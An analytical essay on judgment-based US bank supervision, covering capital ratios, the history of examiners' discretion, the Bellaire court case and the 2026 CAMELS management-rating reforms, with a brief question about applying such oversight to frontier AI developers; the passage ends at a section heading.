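# Judgment-based bank supervision without agreed metrics, and whether it could work for frontier AI

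## What do bank supervisors do that rules cannot?

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials, who can demand information from a bank, inspect its records and press it to change how it operates. Bank regulation is the set of binding rules that apply to all banks of a kind, such as a minimum level of capital. The two have always overlapped. The same agencies usually write the rules and supervise the banks, and part of a supervisor's work is to check that a bank obeys the rules. But supervisors also act when a bank has broken no rule, for example when they conclude that it lends carelessly or that its managers do not understand the risks they are taking. To do this, they need discretion, meaning the legal room to decide what to examine, what counts as a problem and what to do about it.

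According to Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, the United States has more than 7,000 bank examiners, who inspect banks and form the judgments behind the banks' ratings. Each year they cover more than 2,500 bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks.

### Why governments oversee banks

A bank takes in deposits and lends much of the money on. If borrowers default on enough of these loans, the bank cannot pay its depositors back. Other firms also fail and leave creditors unpaid, but Daniel Tarullo argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, a July 2026 paper, that banks warrant special treatment because of moral hazard and the damage that a bank's failure does to outsiders. Tarullo is a Harvard law professor and a former governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so he writes partly from experience of the system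 he criticises.

The moral hazard comes largely from deposit insurance. Since the 1930s a federal fund has repaid depositors, up to a limit, when a US bank fails. Insured depositors therefore have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money, and a bank can take large risks without scaring them off. Access to emergency central bank loans has a similar effect, as does a belief that the government will never let the largest banks fail.

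A bank's failure can also spread to other firms. A bank that cannot repay its debts may cause its creditors to fail. Depositors may pull their money from banks that resemble the one in trouble, as some did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. A bank short of cash may sell assets quickly, which lowers their price and forces every firm that carries the same assets at market value to record a loss. When many banks weaken together, sound businesses cannot borrow and a recession gets deeper. The failed bank's shareholders bear little of this wider harm, so they have little reason to consider it.

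Zero failures would still be the wrong goal, because a bank that took no risk could hold only government bonds and would make no loans. Tarullo's formulation is that regulators should allow the risk of failure to rise only to the point where any more would harm the economy more than the extra lending would help it. Choosing that point is a political decision, and he observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make the banks.

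### What a capital ratio measures

The main tool for limiting the risk is a minimum capital ratio. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which equals what the bank owns minus what it owes. If a bank has loans and bonds worth $100 and owes depositors and other lenders $94, its capital is $6. If it then loses $4 on bad loans, its capital shrinks to $2, and the owners bear the loss rather than the depositors. If it loses $7 instead, it owes $1 more than it owns and is insolvent.

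A capital ratio divides capital by assets. The simplest version, the leverage ratio, counts every asset in full, and for this bank it is 6%. But most capital rules weight each asset by how risky regulators consider it. The table applies weights from the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for US legislators, to the same $100.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
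|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bonds | $20 | 0% | $0 |
| First mortgages on homes | $40 | 50% | $20 |
| Loans to companies | $40 | 100% | $40 |
| Total | $100 | | $60 |

With $6 of capital and $60 of risk-weighted assets, the bank has a capital ratio of 10%. US rules require at least 8%, of which at least 4.5 percentage points must be common equity, which absorbs losses first. They also require a leverage ratio of at least 4%. If the bank sells its Treasury bonds and lends the $20 to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to $80 and its capital ratio falls to 7.5%, below the minimum, but its leverage ratio stays the same.

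Under a 1991 statute, the consequences for a bank that falls below 8% are close to automatic. It may not pay dividends, must limit its growth and has 45 days to file a plan for rebuilding its capital. No official has to form a view of its managers first. The capital requirements do change with politics. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US agencies have issued final and proposed rules since 2025 that would on balance reduce the capital banks must hold. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise more of them.

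### Rules work on stand-ins for risk

Anybody with access to a bank's accounts can check whether it meets a minimum ratio. But regulators care about the probability that the bank will fail, and Tarullo's central point is that nobody can observe that probability. He contrasts this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A rule that told banks to run no more than a 1% risk of failure would be unenforceable because regulators could not measure the risk. They therefore set limits on things they can observe, chiefly capital and liquidity (cash, and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash), and rely on these limits to keep the risk down.

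The contrast is arguably slightly overstated, because a limit on soot is a proxy for the illness that soot causes. But the agency at least measures the substance that does the harm. Capital protects against harm, and the amount a bank needs depends on estimates of how its assets will behave.

Those estimates come mostly from the past performance of each class of asset, and banks adjust to them. Tarullo's example is the credit line, a bank's promise to lend a company up to some amount on demand. Under Basel I, the international capital agreement of 1988, half of the unused part of a line counted as an asset if the line ran for more than a year, and none of it did if the line ran for a year or less. (Tarullo calls these risk weights of 50% and zero, but strictly they are "conversion factors", which are applied before the risk weight.) So at 8%, an unused $100 million line to an ordinary company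 required $4 million of capital if it ran for two years, and none if it ran for 364 days.

Banks then began to sell credit lines that ran for 364 days. *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found little sign of such lines before the early 1990s and a great many soon after Basel I took effect. Short lines also became cheaper relative to long ones. Fees on unused short-term credit fell by 5 to 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or roughly 15% of the average fee, according to *The Cost of Regulatory Capital* (2018), a post by the same economists on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

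Changes in borrowers' demand do not easily explain this pattern. It reversed around 2004, when regulators finalised Basel II, which included a capital charge on most short-term credit lines. Lines of between one and two years, which had not benefited from the exemption, showed no similar shift in price. In the version that Plosser and Santos published in 2024, banks with less capital adjusted their lending most in response to the capital rules, and these were presumably the banks that regulators most wanted to restrain.

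A bank that did this complied fully with the rule. But regulators had presumably set the zero charge for an ordinary mix of short lines, many of them much shorter than a year. Customers are more likely to draw on a 364-day line than on a shorter one, so a portfolio concentrated at 364 days carried more risk than the rule allowed for. Tarullo adds that the public could not see this concentration at the time and that two supervisors at the New York Fed reported it. Plosser and Santos later traced it in a commercial database of loans, which suggests that outsiders with good data can sometimes do part of a supervisor's work, though only after a delay.

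Regulators closed this gap after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 by imposing charges on all committed credit lines, but another seems to have opened. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are "uncommitted" on paper while informally assuring customers that the money will be there. Outsiders would struggle to confirm this hearsay because banks do not formally report uncommitted lines to regulators.

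A bank can also undermine a rule unintentionally. The risk weights are only accurate if the bank lends competently. If it doesn't properly check whether home buyers can afford their repayments, its mortgages are riskier than a 50% weight implies, but its capital ratio is the same. The US rule reserves that weight for mortgages that meet "prudent underwriting standards", and someone has to judge whether they do. Large banks may also use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need to cover trading losses, and a flawed model can understate that amount.

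Using the plain leverage ratio instead does not solve this problem. It requires as much capital against a Treasury bill as against an unsecured loan to a start-up, which gives banks a reason to prefer the riskier asset. Tarullo reports that most regulators keep it as a backstop.

### The work left to supervisors

Investors and depositors cannot easily see any of this. A bank's published accounts show what share of its assets is commercial property loans, but not how carefully the bank vetted the borrowers or what the buildings are worth now. Poor loans may perform well for years, until a shock arrives. Trouble can also build quickly, because a bank can change what it does by redirecting its money, while a manufacturer needs time to retool for a new product.

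Some of this work checks whether banks follow the rules, much as workplace-safety officials inspect factories, and Tarullo treats it as an enhanced form of rule enforcement. The distinctive part of supervision concerns banks that already comply. Supervisors examine how these banks vet borrowers and test their models, and whether a change such as a fall in property prices has left an existing requirement too weak. They can also monitor a new product before anyone knows enough to write a sensible rule about it.

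*The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend, Liberty Street Economics, 2016) describes the same division in terms of information. In its model, regulators can use only hard information, such as a bank's lines of business or the adequacy of its capital. Supervisors can also use soft information, such as the quality of a bank's risk management and whether the bank sidelines it in important decisions. The formal version of the model defines hard information as verifiable and soft information as observable but not verifiable. For example, an examiner may see that nobody listens to the chief risk officer but be unable to prove it.

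In the three economists' model, soft information can be wrong. Regulators first set the hard rules, and the bank then chooses a low-risk or a high-risk course. Supervisors monitor the bank, receive a good or a bad signal, and decide whether to intervene before the loans pay off or default. The signal may be good for a bank in trouble or bad for a sound one. Closer monitoring makes the signal more reliable and also discourages the bank from choosing the high-risk course.

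Supervisors can fit their response to each case, which is their advantage over a rule. But this discretion also makes it hard for them to commit to being harsher than they will want to be when the time comes to act. Banks would take less risk if they expected that harsher treatment.

A single bank failure also reveals very little about the supervisors, since a prudent bank under competent oversight can still have bad luck. Data on many banks are more informative. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) used the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate how oversight affects banks, and found a significant effect on risk. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved hours towards the larger banks, which they estimated raised risk on average across all banks. These results depend on the assumptions of their model, but they suggest that supervisors'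 hours affect risk. Those hours are also scarce. In an earlier post on Liberty Street Economics, they found that a bank twice the size of another received only 62% more hours.

Tarullo would limit this kind of judgment. Where a rule exists, he wants supervisors to protect the balance between lending and safety that the rule reflects, without indirectly raising the requirement or dictating how a bank designs its governance. Where no rule exists, as with liquidity at banks too small for the quantitative liquidity requirements, supervisors have to decide on that balance themselves. Before binding capital ratios arrived in the 1980s, they did this for most of a bank's activities.

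### The agencies

A US bank's supervisor depends mainly on the bank's charter, the licence it operates under. The UK and the euro area each have one principal supervisor for large banks.

- The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, as well as bank holding companies. It is reorganising this work into five regions, as Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October.
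- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which dates from the 1860s, supervises banks with a national charter.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises UK banks and insurers for safety and soundness.
- The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and leaves most of the daily work on smaller ones to national authorities.

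In Tarullo's account, bank supervisors have an agreed metric to protect, the capital ratio. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, so a government that wanted to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, would have to begin with judgment, as bank supervisors did for more than a century.

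## How did supervisors judge banks before there were binding capital ratios?

The first federal capital requirement for US banks was a fixed sum, not a ratio. Under the National Banking Act of 1864, a national bank needed $50,000 of capital in a town of fewer than 6,000 people and $200,000 in a city of more than 50,000, however much it lent. *The History of Supervisory Expectations for Capital Adequacy* (Tufts and Moloney, 2022), a two-part account by two OCC officials, describes how the agencies spent the next 120 years looking for a better measure without agreeing on one. Until the 1980s, whether a bank had too little capital was a matter of examiners' opinion, and for much of that time the law gave the agencies few ways to act on it.

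### Threats in place of remedies

The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, originally had one serious penalty for a national bank that broke the law, which was to close it by placing it in receivership. Closing a bank over a modest breach could deprive a town of credit, so Comptrollers sometimes let violations pass. Examiners could demand changes at a reckless bank, but if it refused, as Tarullo explains, the Comptroller could respond only if the bank was also violating a statutory requirement and he was prepared to close it. The FDIC began in much the same position in the 1930s. Its sanction was to end a bank's deposit insurance, which would soon have closed the bank.

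Supervisors relied on implied threats, and not all of them liked it. Lawrence Murray, who became Comptroller of the Currency after the banking panic of 1907, asked Congress for a law that would take him "out of the category of a common scold" (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025, *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*).

The Comptroller's office had meanwhile developed some informal tools. Examiners graded a bank's loans on a scale from "slow" to "loss", and used the grades to push bankers towards assets they could turn into cash. In a panic, the Comptroller could let a closed bank reopen once a shipment of currency arrived, instead of liquidating it. Later, when Congress made mergers and new branches subject to agency approval, supervisors could withhold approval until a bank dealt with an unrelated weakness. Much of the work was advice. *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025), Conti-Brown and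 Vanatta's history of bank supervision, reproduces the Federal Reserve's 1954 definition of supervision, which included "the rendering of counsel and advice".

A banker could resist supervisors' demands for years. In 1956 the Federal Reserve ordered Continental Bank and Trust, in Utah, to raise more capital. Its president objected that the Fed should not be able to "prescribe any kind of conditions it pleased", and the two sides went to court. According to Federal Reserve History's *Bank Capital Standards* (2024), the case ended several years later when new managers agreed to raise the money, so no court settled whether the Fed had the power to demand it.

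Congress gave supervisors more options between advising a bank and closing it. In 1966 it let the agencies issue cease-and-desist orders against "unsafe or unsound" practices and remove bank officials responsible for serious misconduct. In 1978 it widened the removal power and added civil fines. But a bank was entitled to a hearing before a cease-and-desist order took effect, and could then appeal to a federal court, so the agency had to be able to defend its judgment with evidence.

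### Three agencies, several yardsticks

The agencies used ratios in this period as a starting point, but they disagreed about which one to use. In 1939 the FDIC said that every bank should have capital of at least 10% of the appraised value of its assets. It refused to treat some assets as safer than others, because it thought this would encourage banks to concentrate on whichever type supervisors favoured. From 1948 the OCC instead screened banks by comparing their capital with their loans and investments, excluding US government securities. A bank with $8 of capital and $100 of assets, half Treasury bonds and half loans, would have had a ratio of 8% on the FDIC's measure, below its 10% minimum, and 16% on the OCC's.

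The Federal Reserve's method was more elaborate. Its 1956 form for "Analyzing Bank Capital" assigned a capital charge to each type of asset, added up the charges and compared the total with the bank's actual capital. Under the instructions, the result was "no more than an initial presumption", which an examiner could adjust up or down for the particular bank. In 1952 the Fed's board had concluded that no formula could remove the need for judgment.

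James Saxon, who became Comptroller in 1961, went furthest. In December 1962 he dropped ratios as the main test of a national bank's capital and told examiners to consider eight factors instead:

- the quality of management
- the liquidity of the bank's assets
- its record of earnings, and how much of them it kept
- the quality and character of its owners
- the cost of its premises
- how volatile its deposits might be
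- the quality of its operating procedures
- its capacity to meet the financial needs of its area, given the competition

The list had no weights or passing score. The OCC left it out of the 1971 revision of its manual. Under that revision, ratios were never conclusive alone but mattered once they went "beyond reasonable bounds," which the manual did not define.

Supervisors also used numbers to decide which banks needed closer attention. By the 1970s the OCC gave special attention to any bank whose doubtful assets reached 65% of its adjusted capital. In January 1976 the *Washington Post* revealed that Citibank and Chase Manhattan, two of the three largest banks in the country, were on the OCC's secret list of problem banks. Nine days later, Robert Bloom, a senior OCC official, told a House subcommittee that there was "no magic formula" for finding weak banks and that a bank over the 65% line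 was not necessarily a problem bank. He may well have been right, but the public had no way to check his claim.

### Why the agencies turned to numbers

By then the largest banks had very little capital. At the end of 1974, national banks with at least $5 billion of assets had capital equal to 3.89% of those assets, against 6.47% at smaller ones. Tufts and Moloney also report that the ratio for all national banks fell from 14.2% in 1961 to 7.8% in 1975. This second ratio probably leaves cash and Treasury bonds out of assets. They call it capital to total assets, but that cannot be right, because the 1974 figure for all national banks must have been between 3.89% and 6.47%. Either way, banks were making many more loans for each dollar of capital.

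Two failures made the decline harder to defend. United States National Bank of San Diego collapsed in October 1973 after more than a decade of insider dealing. It was 14 times larger than any bank that had failed since the Depression. A year later Franklin National Bank of New York, once the country's twentieth largest, failed after funding rapid growth with expensive deposits raised through a new London office. At Senate hearings in 1976, Comptroller James Smith said that a severe recession was bound to cause bank losses, and that earnings had covered them.

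Until 1981 the agencies usually compared each bank with others of its size and tried to persuade those with low capital ratios to raise them. *The New Bank Capital Adequacy Standards* (Gilbert, Stone and Trebing, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 1985) describes the minimum ratios that replaced this method. In December 1981 the agencies announced minimum ratios of "primary capital", chiefly shareholders' equity plus reserves for bad loans, to total assets. The FDIC chose 5% for all its banks, while the Fed and the OCC chose 5% for banks with more than $1 billion of assets and 6% for smaller ones. The Fed and the OCC set no minimum for the 17 largest banking organisations, which had prompted most of the concern, and continued to judge them case by case until June 1983.

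These minimums were still guidelines, and a court soon showed that an agency's opinion about capital had little legal force without a rule to support it.

### The Bellaire case

In May 1981 the OCC ordered a small Texas bank to raise its equity from 5.28% of assets to at least 7% within 180 days. The bank appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In *First National Bank of Bellaire v. Comptroller of the Currency* (1983), two of the three judges found that the evidence did not support the order.

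Part of the OCC's difficulty was that its own examiner had given the bank the best possible rating for its assets, liquidity and earnings in June 1980, and the second best for its management. The agency's expert witness predicted that the bank would run short of equity, but he assumed that its assets would grow by 21%, while the examiner expected 10 to 15%. The expert conceded that the examiner was better placed to know. The expert also testified that a ratio of 7 to 7.5% would cover the bank against uncertainty, then said he did not know how much capital it needed for that purpose.

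The remaining evidence was that Bellaire ranked near the bottom of a group of similar banks. The majority answered that a low rank proved nothing, because every bank in the group might be safe. The OCC had considered the 1979 average for all US banks acceptable, and at 5.45% it was barely above Bellaire's figure.

Judge Albert Tate dissented. He pointed out that Bellaire was in the lowest 2% of its peers, that its capital ratio had fallen for five years while theirs rose, and that 67% of the loans reviewed lacked adequate collateral or paperwork. He also agreed with the OCC that strong earnings may reflect luck and that capital exists to cover unforeseen losses. He seems right about this, which weakens the majority's reliance on the bank's good recent record. But the OCC still could not explain why 5.28% was unsafe and 7% was safe, because there was no agreed way to link a capital ratio to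 a bank's chance of failure.

The rest of the ruling makes the same point from the other side. The OCC had also accused the bank of holding land that it was not allowed to keep, lending too much to one of its officers and moving its head office without permission. Each charge rested on a specific statute, and the judges upheld all three. (They rejected one further charge, about loans to a local leasing business.)

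### Congress's answer

Later in 1983 Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act. A Senate committee complained that Bellaire had "clouded the authority" of the agencies, and said it wanted to prevent courts from disturbing their decisions on capital. The Act's text, in the U.S. Code section *Capital adequacy* (2001), requires the agencies to set minimum capital levels and lets them set a level for an individual bank, at their discretion, in light of its "particular circumstances". If a bank falls below its level, the agency may treat that fact alone as an unsafe practice.

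The Act strengthened both rules and supervisory discretion. It created the capital directive, which an agency can issue without the hearing that a cease-and-desist order requires. In 1989 the FDIC used one to order a Louisiana bank to add at least $725,000 of capital and reach a capital ratio of 5.5%. The bank asked the courts to review the decision, but the Fifth Circuit, which had overruled the OCC eight years earlier, refused in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Bank of Coushatta* (1991). It held that the 1983 Act left so much to the agency's discretion that judges had no standard by which to assess a directive, though they could still hear constitutional objections. Supervisors no longer had to prove that a bank was in danger before ordering it to meet its capital requirement.

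Binding capital ratios followed in 1985. The OCC's rule, effective from 15 April, required primary capital of at least 5.5% of assets and total capital, which included some long-term debt, of at least 6%. The FDIC and the Fed adopted the same figures, although the Fed still used the word "guidelines" in the title of its 18 April press release, *Guidelines regarding capital adequacy for state member banks and bank holding companies* (1985). The 5.5% minimum was half a percentage point higher than before for large banks and half a point lower for most small ones supervised by the Fed or the OCC. The change was modest. Of 14,404 banks that Gilbert and colleagues examined, only 419 fell short, and they needed about $1.8 billion in additional capital, nearly $1.1 billion of it at fourteen large banks.

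There was little evidence at the time that the ratios were better than examiners at identifying weak banks. In 1983 the FDIC reviewed four studies of bank failure, and capital ratios did little in any of them to distinguish the banks that failed from those that survived. When the OCC assessed its own rule, it said it was impossible to know how many failures the rule would prevent. Tufts and Moloney record that 581 national banks failed between 1985 and 1993, though nobody can say how many would have failed without the rule. The agencies did gain a standard that they could apply to every bank and enforce.

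They also regarded the 1985 rule as provisional. The acting Comptroller called it an "interim step" within months, and in 1989 the agencies adopted the risk weights of Basel I, an international standard. Its treatment of credit risk largely followed the form that the Fed had devised in the 1950s as a rule of thumb for examiners.

### Had judgment kept the banks safe?

Few US banks failed for most of the period between the Depression and the 1980s. Failures still averaged only 10 a year from 1979 to 1981, then rose to 79 in 1984. Supervisory judgment may have worked until competition changed the business. Franklin National is consistent with this, since it failed in a market for foreign deposits that it had entered only two years earlier.

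The other reading is that the law and safe assets kept banks out of trouble, and that few would have failed even under mediocre examiners. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks from investment banks. Federal rules also capped the interest that banks could offer on deposits, and many states restricted branches, so banks had limited scope to compete for money and put it into something risky. For historical reasons, banks also held unusually safe assets. In June 1945, government securities made up 58% of what national banks owned.

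Deposit insurance complicates both accounts. Depositors' losses fell from $540 million in 1933 to $6.5 million in 1934, the first year of federal insurance. Better examination or safer lending can't explain such a sudden drop. Some of it must reflect the closure of 4,000 banks in 1933, which removed many of the weakest. Supervisors deserve some credit for that, because President Roosevelt closed every bank that March and relied on their assessments to decide which could reopen. But insurance also stopped the runs that had spread failure from one bank to the next.

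The second reading fits the evidence better. The insider dealing in San Diego began in the quiet years, and examiners failed to stop it for over a decade. Supervisors were free to press for more capital as banks replaced government bonds with loans in the 1960s and 1970s, but the capital ratio fell anyway. This evidence is indirect, because no comparable group of banks operated under the same limits without examiners. The limits also depended partly on judgment, since Saxon loosened several of them by reinterpreting the law. Still, the calm of those decades is a weak argument for relying on judgment alone in frontier AI, which largely lacks such limits.

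## How is a bank's management rated under CAMELS?

In 1962, Comptroller James Saxon told examiners to weigh eight factors instead of a ratio, and the first was the quality of a bank's management. Since 1979, the US agencies have rated banks under a common system known as CAMELS, which gives separate scores for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They kept using it after capital ratios became binding in 1985. A bank can meet every ratio and still receive a poor rating, which has legal consequences.

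CAMELS belongs to the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body through which the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and other agencies agree on common standards. It covers more than 8,500 institutions, including credit unions, according to *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The FFIEC last rewrote the system in 1996. In May 2026 it proposed to reduce the influence of the management rating, and on 4 December it announced a final version.

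### From the examination to the rating

US law requires a full examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for small banks in good condition. Examiners read loan files, test the bank's controls and models, and question its managers. They then score six components from 1 (best) to 5.

| Component | What examiners assess |
|---|---|
| Capital | Whether the bank has enough capital for its particular risks |
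| Asset quality | How likely its loans and investments are to lose money, and how carefully it lends |
| Management | How well the board and executives run the bank and control its risks |
| Earnings | The level, trend and reliability of its profits |
| Liquidity | Whether it can meet its payments without selling assets at a heavy loss |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much a change in interest rates or other market prices could hurt its earnings or capital |

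Examiners use judgment in rating all six components. Under the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), a bank's capital can earn a 3 even if it exceeds the legal minimum, because examiners assess whether it is enough for the risks the bank runs. The FFIEC left comparisons with similar banks out of the rating definitions to avoid "over reliance on statistical comparisons", although examiners still look at them. When some commenters objected that the factors were subjective, the FFIEC replied that subjectivity and judgment "cannot be eliminated". It trusted examiners to apply them reasonably, given their experience and knowledge of the bank.

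Examiners then give the bank a composite rating, also from 1 to 5. The composite is usually close to the component ratings, but it is not their average. Examiners can weight some components more heavily, depending on the bank, and consider anything that bears significantly on its soundness. A composite of 1 or 2 means the bank is sound. A 3 means it needs more supervision than normal, though it appears unlikely to fail. At 4 failure is "a distinct possibility", and at 5 it is highly probable without outside help.

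The lead examiner only proposes these ratings, and more senior staff at the agency review the draft report before the bank receives it. The final report, which goes to the board and senior executives, includes both the composite and the component scores. The agencies began to disclose the component scores only around the start of 1997, after commenters on the 1996 revision asked for them. The report may also contain matters requiring attention, or MRAs, which are written instructions to the bank to correct a weakness.

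CAMELS ratings are confidential, and a bank generally cannot challenge its own in public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CAMELS reform arrives*, 2026). Confidentiality protects a weak bank from a run, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether examiners' ratings were sensible. One suggested compromise, reported by Morgan Lewis, is to publish composite ratings after a delay of 90 or 180 days.

### What the management component covers

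The 1996 text defines the component as the ability of the board and management "to identify, measure, monitor, and control the risks of an institution's activities" and to run the bank safely, efficiently and within the law. The table lists the twelve factors examiners consider and what the FFIEC proposed to do with each (Federal Register, 2026).

| Factor in the 1996 text | May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
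| Oversight by the board and management | Keep |
| Ability to plan for and respond to risks from changing conditions or new products | Keep |
| Adequate internal policies and controls, and whether staff follow them | Narrow to the effectiveness of controls |
| Accurate and timely management information and risk monitoring | Keep |
| Audits and internal controls | Keep, and add recordkeeping |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | Keep |
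| Responsiveness to auditors and supervisors | Remove |
| Management depth and succession | Remove |
| Whether one person or group dominates the board and management | Keep |
| Reasonable pay policies and avoidance of self-dealing | Keep, but test for "excessive" pay, and add conflicts of interest |
| Willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs | Remove |
| The bank's overall performance and risk profile | Remove, because other ratings cover it |

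An examiner can document some of these fairly easily, such as whether a bank corrected a problem that its auditors reported last year. Others depend on impressions. If a chief executive dominates the board, the only trace in the minutes may be that nobody ever votes against him. In Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend's model, supervisors can observe this kind of soft information but can't prove it.

The standard also depends on the bank's size and complexity. A small lender can earn a top rating with basic controls if its directors follow its daily business closely, while a large, complicated bank needs formal systems. A twenty-person bank has little use for an elaborate committee structure. As a result, a management rating of 2 can reflect different practices at different banks.

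Under the 1996 definitions, management can get a 2 despite minor weaknesses if the bank is addressing them. It gets a 3 if its performance needs improvement, or if its risk management is less than satisfactory for the bank's activities. The definition of a 3 doesn't require examiners to show that the weakness has cost the bank money or is likely to.

Examiners also consider management's ability to control risk when they score each of the other five components, and they give the management component "special consideration" when they choose the composite. The FFIEC's reason was that a bank's risk depends heavily on how well its managers can respond to changing circumstances and handle new products. Earnings and loan losses mostly reflect decisions that managers have already made, so a supervisor who wants to know how a bank will cope with something new has to judge its managers.

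### What a low rating costs a bank

In 1996 the FFIEC described CAMELS as an internal tool for supervisors, though it noted that some regulations already referred to the ratings. They now have several direct consequences:

- **Insurance premiums.** The FDIC uses the ratings when it sets the price of a bank's deposit insurance, so a worse rating can mean a higher premium.
- **"Well managed" status.** The Bank Holding Company Act counts a bank as well managed only if its composite is 1 or 2 and its management rating, where it has one, is at least satisfactory. The status lets a bank or its parent start certain new activities without asking for approval first. A financial group that loses it must agree with the Federal Reserve on how to recover it, and the Fed can restrict its activities in the meantime.
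- **Mergers.** The agencies must consider a bank's managerial resources when they decide on a merger application, which makes a low management rating a serious obstacle.
- **Enforcement.** A composite of 3 may lead to informal or formal action. At 4, formal action is necessary in most cases.

The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which lobbies for large banks, relied on this change of role when it asked the agencies to rewrite the system. The argument has some merit. A rough score is acceptable for deciding which banks examiners should visit more often, but when the same score determines whether a bank can expand, the bank has a stronger claim to know how examiners arrived at it.

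Ratings may also affect borrowers. The FFIEC's proposal cites a 2017 study by Kupiec, Lee and Rosenfeld, who found much lower loan growth at banks after a downgrade. They tried to control for other influences, but examiners downgrade troubled banks, which would probably have lent less anyway. If a bank was lending badly, the supervisor may also have wanted it to lend less.

### One bank under two sets of definitions

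Suppose a bank scores 1 for capital and liquidity, 2 for asset quality, earnings and sensitivity to market risk, and 3 for management. The average is 1.8, but examiners do not use it.

Under the 1996 text, a bank rated 3 for management can receive a composite of 2, because a 2 generally allows component ratings as weak as 3. But a 2 also requires satisfactory overall risk management, and examiners who rate management 3 have often found risk management unsatisfactory. They must also give management special consideration, so the composite is likely to be 3. They could still justify a 2 if the weakness were limited and the managers were clearly able and willing to fix it.

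The FFIEC's May 2026 proposal would make the outcome depend more on why management received the 3. Under the proposed definition, weak risk management generally justifies a 3 only if it causes "material financial risk" to the bank. Management can also receive a 3 if the bank has unreliable financial or regulatory reports, has failed to safeguard its assets, or is in significant breach of the law. The table applies both sets of definitions to three versions of the same bank.

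| What examiners found | 1996 text | May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Managers are slow to act on supervisors' recommendations and nobody is ready to succeed the chief executive, but examiners see no threat to the bank's finances | Management 3, composite probably 3 | Management 2, composite 2 |
| Weak fraud controls in a payments business could cost the bank much of its capital | Management 3, composite 3 | Management 3, composite 3 |
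| Regulatory reports are unreliable, though the errors hide no large risk and break no law in a significant way | Management 3, composite 2 or 3 | Management 3, composite probably 2 |

In the first version, the proposal removes both factors that examiners relied on. In the second, the composite stays at 3 because the proposed definition of a composite 3 covers inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk, the same finding that justified the 3 for management. So the proposal would protect banks mainly by making it harder for examiners to rate management a 3. Where examiners could still do so because of material financial risk, the composite would tend to be a 3 as well.

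The management score matters even when the composite is 2, because "well managed" status depends on both by statute. The third bank would lose that status under either text, while the first would lose it only under the 1996 text, not under the proposal.

The FFIEC considered going further, asking commenters whether a management rating worse than 2 should be "rare" and need extra justification when all the other components are satisfactory. Such a rule would cover all three versions of this bank.

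The change is greater for a composite of 4, the grade at which formal enforcement becomes the norm. The 1996 definition refers to "serious financial or managerial deficiencies", so very poor management alone could justify a 4. The proposed definition describes a bank with deficient financial performance. A profitable bank with reckless managers would not fit that description until its results got worse.

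### Had management become too important?

The FFIEC based its proposal partly on a study of the ratings its member agencies gave from 2000 to 2025. The study suggested that management had influenced the composite rating more than any other component, "particularly in recent years". Banks had complained about this for some time. In American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*, an industry representative welcomed the proposal and said management had carried "undue weight".

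The finding is weaker support for that complaint than it looks. Examiners were told in 1996 to give management special consideration, so a strong link between management and the composite is partly evidence that they followed instructions. An examiner's low opinion of a bank as a whole may also lower its management score, because the twelve factors include the bank's overall performance. The FFIEC's notice reports the conclusion without giving the correlations, so outsiders cannot judge how large the difference between components was. The notice also lacks the evidence that would show management had too much weight, namely that banks with low management scores but sound finances later did no worse than other banks.

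The agencies also worried, independently of this statistic, that time spent on policies and paperwork distracts banks and examiners from larger dangers. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, said that internal controls and risk management would remain relevant but that ratings should focus on "fundamental financial risks". In NCUA's *Agencies request comment* (2026), Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FFIEC and is the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, promised a shift towards "transparency, quantitative factors, and predictability".

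Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, also welcomed a move away from "process-heavy oversight" in a statement from the OCC (2026). He was particularly concerned about double counting, in which one weakness lowers more than one rating. For example, if a bank has a poor model of its interest-rate risk, examiners might mark down both its sensitivity to market risk and its management for the same flaw. The FFIEC heard this complaint in 1996 and rejected it, reasoning that a single problem can affect several parts of a bank. The 2026 proposal would partly address the complaint by replacing the broad references to management's ability in the other five components with narrower tests, such as whether a bank forecasts its cash flows effectively.

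Double counting is a problem if supervisors treat the six ratings as independent evidence. But a flawed model and managers' failure to notice it for three years are separate problems, and a rule against counting the same finding twice could lead examiners to ignore the managers' failure.

### Lost warning signs and an undefined test

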